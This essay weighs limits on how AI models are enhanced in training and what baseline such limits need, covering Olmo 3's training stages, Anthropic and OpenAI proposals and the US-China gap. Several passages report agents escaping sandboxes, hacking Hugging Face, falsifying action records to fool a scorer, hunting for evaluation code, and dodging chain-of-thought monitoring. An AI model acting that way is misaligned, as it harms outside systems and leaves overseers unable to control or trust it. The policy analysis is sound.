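# Limits on How AI Models May Be Enhanced During Training, and Whether Such Limits Need a Shared Baseline

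## How AI models are enhanced during training, and what a baseline could be

Companies train large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, by using software to adjust billions of numbers inside each model, called weights, until its outputs improve. An enhancement is any change during training that makes a model more capable. Examples include more text, more computing power, better algorithms, practice at set tasks and imitation of a stronger model. Since September 2026, leading laboratories, researchers and legislators have argued over whether to limit some of these. Anyone who drafts such a limit has to choose a baseline to compare the enhanced model with.

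### One model from raw text to release

Outsiders know little about how companies develop the most advanced models (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Much more is known about Olmo 3, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) released the data, the code and saved copies of the model from every stage of training, and Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*) later published the resources each stage consumed. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, is far weaker than the leading commercial models of late 2026, but it was trained in the usual stages.

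The first was pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of data. These pieces, called tokens, are short words or parts of longer ones. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Olmo 3 32B was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and computer code, which took about six weeks on 512 and later 1,024 specialised chips (GPUs). Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, put leading models at around 15 trillion tokens and cited an estimate of 300 trillion for all the text in the world. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little practice in using it on request.

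Developers track this stage by the pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. If the model gave the correct token a probability *p*, the error on that token is −log *p*, so a lower loss is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a loss of 2 in base-2 logarithms, or about 1.39 in natural ones. Its perplexity, the same quantity before taking the logarithm, is 4, so the loss is also called "log-perplexity". Because developers split text into tokens in different ways, researchers often use a fairer measure to compare models, bits per byte, which divides the total error by the number of bytes in the text (a plain English letter is one byte).

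Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb, which *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) applies, is six operations per weight per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For Olmo 3, that gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 10^24 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* equates 10^27 FLOP with running an ordinary laptop for 30 million years, so Olmo 3's pretraining would take that laptop about 30,000 years. Generating text takes less compute, about two operations per weight per token, because the weights don't change.

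Two shorter steps followed. In midtraining, the developers trained two copies of the model on 100 billion tokens each, rich in mathematics, code and questions with answers, and merged the copies. They then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens weighted towards long documents, after which it could handle inputs of up to 65,000 tokens. Ettinger and colleagues count both steps as part of building the base model, yet they included worked reasoning in the midtraining data to prepare the model for later training. Anyone writing a rule that treats "pretraining" differently from the rest of training would have to decide which side such a step falls on.

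Post-training is all training after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Olmo 3 Think, the variant that reasons before it answers, was fine-tuned on about 22 billion tokens of examples, many of which included written reasoning, known as a chain of thought. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the use of a chain of thought with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that replied immediately answered "a sugar cube", while one that first wrote out its reasoning listed a pencil, a candle and coffee beans before answering with the coffee bean. After fine-tuning, Olmo's developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. This step, known as preference tuning, takes little compute.

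The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Many of the tasks were mathematics or programming problems, where a computer can check the result. The attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and producing them took about eight times as long as learning from them. Morrison and colleagues report that this stage raised the model's scores by 8 to 13 points on tests of following instructions and 5 to 6 points on tests of complex reasoning, compared with the model after preference tuning. After the first release, the developers continued the best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and published the stronger result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

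The table gives the final training runs for the 32-billion-weight Think model, with chip time from Morrison and colleagues.

| Stage | What it added | Material | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Broad knowledge and command of language | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, papers and code | 1,050,000 |
| Midtraining | Mathematics, code, question answering | Two runs of 100 billion tokens | 29,000 |
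| Long-context training | Use of long documents | 100 billion tokens | 23,000 |
| Fine-tuning | Written reasoning before an answer | Two runs of about 22 billion tokens | 18,000 |
| Preference tuning | Better choice between possible answers | Pairs of better and worse answers | 700 |
| Reinforcement learning | Higher scores on reasoning and instructions | The model's own attempts, 18.7 billion tokens | 96,000 |

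Reinforcement learning took about 9% as much chip time as pretraining, but far less computation relative to pretraining. At six operations per parameter per token, learning from 18.7 billion tokens took roughly 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, about a third of one percent of the pretraining total. Generating the model's attempts adds little to that unless the developers discarded most of them. Much of the gap arises because generation is slow, and the chips that update the weights sat idle about three quarters of the time while other chips generated attempts. A cap on chip time would therefore constrain this stage more than a cap on FLOP, which would barely affect it.

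Both counts also leave out most of the effort. Experiments, failed runs and trials of different settings took 82% of the 8.34 million GPU-hours used for the whole Olmo 3 family. Producing artificial training data took another 4.9 million hours on a separate supercomputer with different chips. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that final training runs also take a small share of research and development computing at three major AI companies, between 10 and 23%.

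The results of training depend on algorithms as well as compute and data, because better algorithms let a developer get more out of both. Ettinger and colleagues made their reinforcement learning four times faster through better software. Their model also came close to Qwen 3, a Chinese model of the same size, with about a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", takes even fewer resources. Bengio and colleagues mention highly capable models that researchers fine-tuned this way on as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it spreads capability more readily than it advances the frontier.

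Commercial laboratories have come to rely more on post-training, though the shift has not been steady. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a single pipeline in 2022 and 2023, a focus on large-scale reinforcement learning by 2025, and recipes in 2026 that train many specialist models and merge them into one. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reads OpenAI's figures as showing that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, and that pretraining has improved again since. An executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to several laboratories, said that more than half of the company's training work now involves reinforcement learning, up from less than a quarter six months before (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). This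 work requires a new kind of human labour, because people must build a practice environment for each kind of task, such as an imitation banking website with almost every step a customer might take.

Before release, developers combine the model with other software, including a chat window, filters for harmful content, web access, and "scaffolding" that lets it plan and use tools as an agent. Companies continue to fine-tune models after release. A model can also have effects without being released, because its developer can use it internally.

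### AI models that help to build their successors

The most consequential internal use of AI models is AI research itself. Olmo's artificial training data is a modest example, and Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has gone much further. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a human supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of a task under close direction. It did none of the work with full autonomy. About 30,000 AI agents were running at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform.

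These figures come from a prototype index that Anthropic built from its own records, including staff messages. They measure the share of work led by AI, which is not the same as a gain in speed. Anthropic also says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, who could check such numbers. Even if the figures have a wide margin of error, AI labour is now an input to training, alongside data, compute, algorithms and human labour.

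### Four things a rule could limit

Rules on AI training can be grouped much like rules for safer roads. A government can ration fuel, forbid certain engine modifications, cap speed, or close some streets to some vehicles.

A rule on inputs limits what goes into training, most often compute. Existing law uses compute mainly as a trigger for duties. Caputo describes the two best-known examples: the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and a US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its threshold at 10^26. Inputs are relatively easy to count, but they track capability less well than they used to. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in a post that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*,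 an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

A rule on methods limits how developers train, regardless of how much training they do. It might forbid reinforcement learning on tasks such as breaking into computers. A rule on capability limits how capable the resulting model may be, however it was trained. Capability could be measured by prediction error, performance on one dangerous task, or a capability index, which combines results on many tests into a single score. A rule on internal use limits what a company may do with a model it has already trained. Kaplan has proposed one such rule, a delay before a developer uses a new frontier model to build the next one.

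Each kind of limit would apply differently to the extra 21 days of reinforcement learning behind Olmo 3.1. This training used about 113,000 GPU-hours, roughly a tenth of the chip time for pretraining, so a compute limit set with pretraining in mind would hardly affect it. A limit on the length of reinforcement learning would restrict it directly. A capability limit would apply only if the model's higher scores exceeded the threshold, and a rule on internal use would apply only once the developers used the new model in their own research.

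### Three meanings of "baseline"

A common scale is a single measure that anyone can apply in the same way to every developer's models. Speed limits depend on such a scale, since every car's speed is measured in kilometres per hour. For AI models, the candidates include pretraining loss, bits per byte and capability indices. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, argues for using pretraining loss to compare developers.

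A reference version is a recorded state of one developer's model and training process, against which to judge later changes. Olmo's developers have published such records as saved copies of the weights, or checkpoints, along with the data and code that produced them. Anyone can compare Olmo 3 Think with Olmo 3.1 Think and attribute the difference to a longer run of the same reinforcement learning, without knowing how either compares with Claude.

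"Baseline" can also mean a minimum safety standard that everyone must meet, like the brake and light checks every car has to pass. For an AI company, this might be a required level of protection against theft of its model's weights. Such a standard is important, but a company can meet it without anyone knowing how much more capable its model has become. From here on, "shared baseline" means a common scale, a reference version, or both, but not a minimum safety standard.

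### Why the question became pressing in late 2026

In September 2026, after OpenAI had paused some training because its agents broke into another company's systems, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slower pace. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax", as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The companies proposed pacing, which means deliberately controlling how fast capabilities grow without halting development. In November, the evaluation group METR used Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). At the end of that month, Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would agree not to cross until they could monitor AI better.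 He also warned that AI-driven research could bring a surge of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. Within a week, Kaplan replied that pretraining loss was not a sufficient basis for those limits.

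## Deciding whether to limit training methods at all

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree over how to measure a limit, but both accept the need for one, which many people do not. The argument goes back at least to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that such a pause made little sense at the time because the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra months. He now favours slowing down, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test in July 2026.

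Instead of limiting training, governments could test models before release. Most early AI policy took this approach, as David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) noted in *Why we should regulate AI before development*. Anyone who wants to limit training has to show that testing before release comes too late or misses something. The July incident is the best-documented evidence that it does.

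### The July 2026 incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the practice environments were supposed to block internet access and communication between agents, which are copies of a model working on separate tasks. The agents got around both restrictions through Artifactory, a shared service for installing software. On 12 May, one agent left a note there asking others for a missing file. On 26 May, another used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. By 4 July, the agents' traffic had brought the service down. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. An OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the managers who handled the July outage did not know that agents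 had been using the service as a message board.

On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The company ran the models with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to see what they could do. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a new message board were among those 198.

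Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined the records at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials that users had exposed on the internet. A day later agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Other agents gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company disclosed its part in the attack two days later. It reported no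 effect on its customers' data.

The agents were trying to pass the test, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as answers. They wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the codes, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the program worked. The attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI then reviewed its training records. During one run that contributed to the main model responsible, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and increasingly passed data to each other without permission. Training reinforced the searching, which OpenAI thinks may have contributed to the attack. It believes the unauthorised data sharing grew out of legitimate training in teamwork.

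The incident is weaker evidence for training limits than it may seem. The link between training and the attack rests on OpenAI's own analysis, and OpenAI has not reported training the same model without the suspect tasks for comparison. The outside investigators spent six days on site, focused on the period from 7 to 13 July, and did not cover the earlier training. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report. The main model was about the same scale as another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a compute cap that permitted Sol would probably have permitted it too. Better isolation of one software service might have prevented the incident. The agents also showed little sign of trying to escape human control. Many explored ways to falsify the records of their actions, but in every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, they did so to fool the scoring program.

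### Why a check before release may come too late

Still, the incident shows that a model can do damage while its developer is training or testing it, and a rule that applies only at release does nothing to prevent this. The problem is not limited to OpenAI, since Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. A model can also be stolen before release. Janků gives the example of Meta's LLaMA model, which spread beyond the people Meta meant to have it.

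Developers also cannot fully predict what training will produce. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the company's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. He writes that the results also become harder to interpret as models improve, partly because current algorithms raise easily measured skills faster than others. For example, on 7 August 2026, while training and testing the model that became GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that the model might have reached the level of hacking ability that the company's safety rules call "Critical". OpenAI then had to move the model's work into more secure environments, and many tasks stopped until they could be moved.

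Unpredictability is a reason to train models in smaller steps and test them between steps. It is a weaker reason to ban a particular method, because a regulator who cannot foresee which abilities will appear will also struggle to choose which method to ban. Even with tests between steps, a sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and hide dangerous abilities, as Janků warned. Developers can also add abilities after a test, through fine-tuning or scaffolding.

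The July agents clearly knew that a program would score them. Some had read the paper and code behind ExploitGym, and they discussed the scoring at length. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified commands, where the record showed a different action from the one the agent had taken. This is good evidence that test records can mislead, but not that models hide their abilities, since these agents were trying to look more successful than they were.

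Pachocki adds that OpenAI's main tool for studying how its models behave, reading their chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, is also becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, which OpenAI has to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. If behaviour on tests and written reasoning both become less trustworthy, records of how a developer trained the model become more valuable, which is a strong reason to let outsiders inspect training, whether or not the law also limits it.

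### Whether AI is outrunning oversight

The case for limiting the pace of progress also depends on showing that capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to oversee them. The evidence that capabilities are growing quickly is strong. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer set of harder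 tasks with checkable answers.

These trends alone do not show that AI is accelerating its own development, because the change Epoch AI found began in 2024, before agents did much research. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which suggests that a single family of training methods can change the pace of the whole field.

The best evidence of how much AI contributes to AI research comes from inside the companies. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August. OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August, up from less than one before June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. But agents did very little of the high-level planning, and over the previous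 six months more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Tripling the hours worked does not triple the speed of research if people still have to choose the direction and step in to help the agents.

There is no equivalent measure of oversight, only expert judgement. Most notably, Pachocki thinks no laboratory has solved alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. His view carries weight because he has better access to the evidence than almost anyone and his conclusion is awkward for his employer. But a regulator could not turn that view into a permitted rate of progress without a way to measure how well oversight is keeping up.

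### OpenAI's two pauses

If one company could make AI development safer by slowing down alone, there would be less need for a common rule. OpenAI has tried this twice. On 20 July, after discovering the intrusion into its systems, it shut down the service that ran code for training and later restored it with restrictions. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also expanded its monitoring, which added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitored.

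OpenAI's data show that restricting one class of model can easily shift work to others. In the week after 7 August, when Astra had to move into more secure environments, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that fall. These figures imply that the total allocation fell by only about 2%. Some of the diverted computing may have gone to harmless or useful work, but policymakers should not assume that restricting one class of model will slow a developer's overall research.

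OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The second pause began on 20 September, when an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet addresses (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). It ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

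So a leading company can stop some training for a week or two without its competitors doing the same. Just before the first pause became public, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause as long as its own safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Neither pause showed whether a company could hold back for a year while rivals kept going. It is also unclear whether the pauses made the models safer, because OpenAI changed its security, monitoring and alignment training during the same period.

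Pachocki's explanation of OpenAI's strategy is better evidence that companies cannot slow down alone. He writes that the company directs its research towards AI that improves itself because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He also denies that greatly accelerating this research is the right choice for the field as a whole. A common limit could help companies slow down, but it would need clearer terms than OpenAI set for itself. The company promised to resume training in September only when it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI could judge this by its own standards, but competitors would need to know that a shared rule meant the same thing for each of them.

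### Regulating use instead of research

Opponents of training limits argue that training is the wrong thing to regulate. Howard (2023) made this case early and in detail in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that a model is a mathematical function that turns some numbers into others, so it cannot harm anyone until somebody uses it. He compared models to computers and pens, whose makers do not have to guarantee that nobody will misuse them. He wanted governments to regulate high-risk applications, hold people liable for the harm they cause, protect sensitive infrastructure, and require disclosure when someone connects AI to that infrastructure.

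Howard's distinction between development and use fits pretraining reasonably well, since the model only predicts text. It fits reinforcement learning badly because the model runs code and operates tools during that training, so its developer is already using it. OpenAI's agents, for example, first reached the internet during training, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

This reply doesn't rule out a narrower version of Howard's view, in which the law would treat training and internal testing as uses and regulate what a model can connect to, but not how capable it becomes. Much of OpenAI's response in August took this approach by strengthening the isolation of code and networks. This would leave research freer than a limit on training methods, but it depends on containment improving as fast as the models do. The escape in September, after the company had begun tightening security,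 is a reason to doubt that it will.

Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, another response to the 2023 letter, focused on practical problems. Someone would have to decide how large a system must be for the rule to apply, who measures it, and whether the rule covers techniques that produce powerful models with less training. Without a whistleblower, violations would be almost impossible to detect, because data and computers have many permitted uses. As a temporary ban neared its end, people would disagree about whether to extend, lift or replace it.

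Embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan, would solve part of the detection problem, since they could watch training from inside the company. The definition problem has become harder since 2023. A more recent Lawfare commentary criticises state and federal proposals because they treat AI as a static, uniform technology, and warns that their definitions may not fit future models. Developers have changed their training methods several times since the Brookings piece appeared, so a law that names today's methods could soon miss the most important ones.

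### Safety research and defence also need capable models

Some training methods make models both more capable and safer. Pachocki gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. It was essential to the first AI assistants and is also a way to make models behave as people want. Monitoring a chain of thought became possible only because developers had trained models to reason in writing. Pachocki also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol because of advances that took OpenAI a long time to develop. A broad ban on reinforcement learning would also block this kind of safety work.

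Amodei replies that researchers now have plenty to study. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two, if developers used it for alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. This is persuasive for research that existing models can support, but less so for problems that appear only in stronger models. A pause can also delay safety work. When OpenAI moved its research into more secure environments in August, it gave priority to safety and alignment work, but even that work was delayed. A limit that exempted safety research would hinder it less, but regulators would have to judge which experiments qualify, and a developer could describe much of its ordinary post-training as alignment work.

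The argument from defence is that a limit that slowed only the leading developers would give defenders less time with better tools before attackers obtained something similar. Pachocki thinks the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to build protection against dangerous AI made by others. He sees a narrow window in which the best available models can help secure critical systems. Howard argued in 2023 that wide access to powerful models would let more experts find and counter threats. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon reach hacking abilities comparable to those of its July agents.

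Yet much of this defensive work can use existing models, so a limit on training the next model would not interrupt it. More powerful models protect nobody if their developers cannot control them, as Hugging Face discovered. Pachocki himself warns against letting the need for defence become "an excuse for recklessness". His argument supports giving defenders early access to strong models, but it supports continued training only where attackers would otherwise catch up.

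### Who would gain at home

Howard worried most about power. People with full access to a model can modify it and use it to build better ones, while everyone else gets a restricted service such as a chat window. He argued that if developers needed a licence to train at the frontier, new companies would find it harder to compete, and the licensing body might end up serving the companies it was meant to regulate.

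In 2026 the suspicion has fallen on Amodei in particular. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slowdown. Karpf objects to letting the leading companies set the rules, but he still wants regulation and considers a race between unregulated companies the worst option.

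One reply is to apply limits only to the largest developers, and the Lawfare commentary notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for sparing smaller companies. This would protect newcomers until they approached the frontier. Among the leading companies, a limit that allowed each the same amount of improvement every year would keep the current leader ahead, while a fixed ceiling would let the others catch up.

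However, exempting small companies does not address Howard's point about access. A company that has to delay a model's release can still use it internally in the meantime, which widens the gap between insiders and the public. A limit on training is better in this respect than a limit on release, because it restricts the company's private capabilities as well as its products.

### Whether China would overtake the United States

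In Washington, the most influential objection to limits is that other countries would carry on. The Brookings commentary noted in 2023 that a US moratorium would have no force abroad. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, put the US lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). Advocates of limits take this objection seriously. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

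The objection assumes that Chinese progress would continue at its present speed if American companies slowed down. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, challenged that assumption. It estimated that Chinese models were six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow American work.

The first figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which compared models by their public release dates and found an average gap of about seven months. The second relies on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The top US laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimated that Chinese companies recover about six and a half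 months by distilling American models. Adding those months to the observed gap gives the 13 to 14 months.

The present gap is more certain, though sources differ on it too. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts it at three to six months, and cites an estimate by Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, that it could almost double without distillation. Khan and the Institute for Progress roughly agree on the proportion, but not necessarily on the number of months. The ChinaTalk author would add two months to the present lead, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months before release.

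Nobody can observe how China would do without American models, so the larger figure depends on assumptions about compute and on a few experiments. In one, DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. This shows that distillation works well on a weak model, but not how many months a company near the frontier gains from it.

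Distillation is only part of what Chinese companies gain by following American ones. They can also buy training data and practice environments more cheaply a few months after American companies have paid for them, and adopt techniques that others have shown to work. The ChinaTalk author therefore suspects that the true benefit is somewhat more than six and a half months. Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, also appears to see this dependence. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly because copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make Claude hard to surpass.

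If the estimates are roughly right, a slower American frontier would give Chinese developers less to copy, so they would slow down too. The compute figures also suggest that a moderate restriction would shorten the American lead less than people might expect. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings. If each doubling contributes equally, it accounts for a little over three months of the 13, and American companies that gave up half their compute would lose about that much of their lead. The ChinaTalk author concludes that limits on compute or methods would eliminate much of the lead but probably not all of it, while delays to public release would probably preserve it. An indefinite American halt would still not be safe, because Chinese laboratories also do original research and would eventually move ahead.

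The relevant figures are also changing quickly. Remote access to computers abroad provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute, and smuggled chips provide another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. New US rules threaten that remote access. Anthropic says its latest defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways round these defences. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the gap could grow to nine months.

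A larger lead would give the United States more room to slow down, but it might not make Washington more willing. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the anxiety comes more from perceived threats than from measured capabilities, so the demand to get further ahead first could postpone limits forever. A law could avoid this by stating in advance how large a lead would permit a slowdown. It would also need a fixed way to measure that lead. When the testing company Artificial Analysis recently changed the method behind its index, Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the tests it had added.

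## Choosing what the rule limits

A legislature that decided to slow AI development would still have to specify what developers may not do. Proposals range from banning whole fields of research to supervising any company that spends enough money on AI. Most leave room for substitution. When a rule caps one input to training, developers shift their effort to the others. Just as drivers buy more efficient cars when a government rations petrol, a developer short of compute has reason to look for better algorithms.

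### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps, none of which specifies what a developer would have to stop doing. Companies and governments could take them in any order. Frontier companies would host embedded evaluators, who would assess both the training process and the finished models. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, bearing in mind how hard it is to verify compliance. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei adds that if companies in democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

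His second essay, from 30 November, is more concrete. Amodei outlines a law with five elements, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details. The law would apply only to frontier companies:

1. Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as at release. They would also report serious incidents.
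2. Government agencies or licensed testers would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company would take in embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it helped to develop the next frontier models, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
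5. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The wait and the capability thresholds would slow development directly. Amodei prefers such thresholds to caps on compute, but he proposes no figures and would let a qualified agency set them. thezvi doubts that the assessments and tests would achieve much alone, because the major laboratories already test their models and a company could manipulate its risk report.

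On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

Some rules that sound like pacing would not slow development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes restrictions on a company's inputs or methods from longer waits before public release. It does not count longer waits as pacing, because a company can keep improving its models in private at full speed before releasing them. The article credits Anton Leicht of Carnegie and others with laying out how the United States might pace AI development.

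### Banning kinds of research

The broadest restriction on methods comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international agreement to stop the development of more advanced AI. *Article VIII* of its draft treaty lists five kinds of "restricted research": better methods for creating frontier models, training methods that work across scattered or consumer hardware, approaches to AI beyond machine learning, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs.

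A division of the treaty's agency would classify all such research as either controlled or banned. Countries would have to monitor controlled research and let the agency review it. They would have to prevent banned research within their borders and could not fund, teach or publish it anywhere. The agency could revise the classifications as conditions changed.

The treaty defines better methods very broadly, to include any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would raise their capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. If Olmo had been a frontier model, the software that made its reinforcement learning four times faster would have qualified. Work that only made a finished model cheaper to run would also qualify. Many alignment methods would too, and safety researchers would depend on the agency to classify their work as controlled.

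Defining research by its effect at least avoids tying the ban to today's techniques. AlphaGo, a state-of-the-art system in 2016, does not fit neatly into the present division between pretraining, post-training and use, according to a note to the treaty text. But the agency would then have to decide whether a method "improves" capabilities, which requires something to compare it with. It could use a fixed reference, such as the best methods known on the day the treaty took effect.

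A research ban alone would slow the progress of algorithms but leave developers free to scale up existing ones. A laboratory could buy more chips, train on more text, or run its reinforcement learning for longer, as Olmo's developers did. The ban therefore needs to be paired with a cap on compute.

### Capping the compute in one training run

A cap on training compute leaves the opposite gap, because it restricts scale and lets algorithms improve. Suppose that a law forbids any training run above 10^26 FLOP and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The figure of three is only illustrative. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some starting date. For a developer that trains at the cap,

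effective compute after *t* years = 10^26 × 3^*t*

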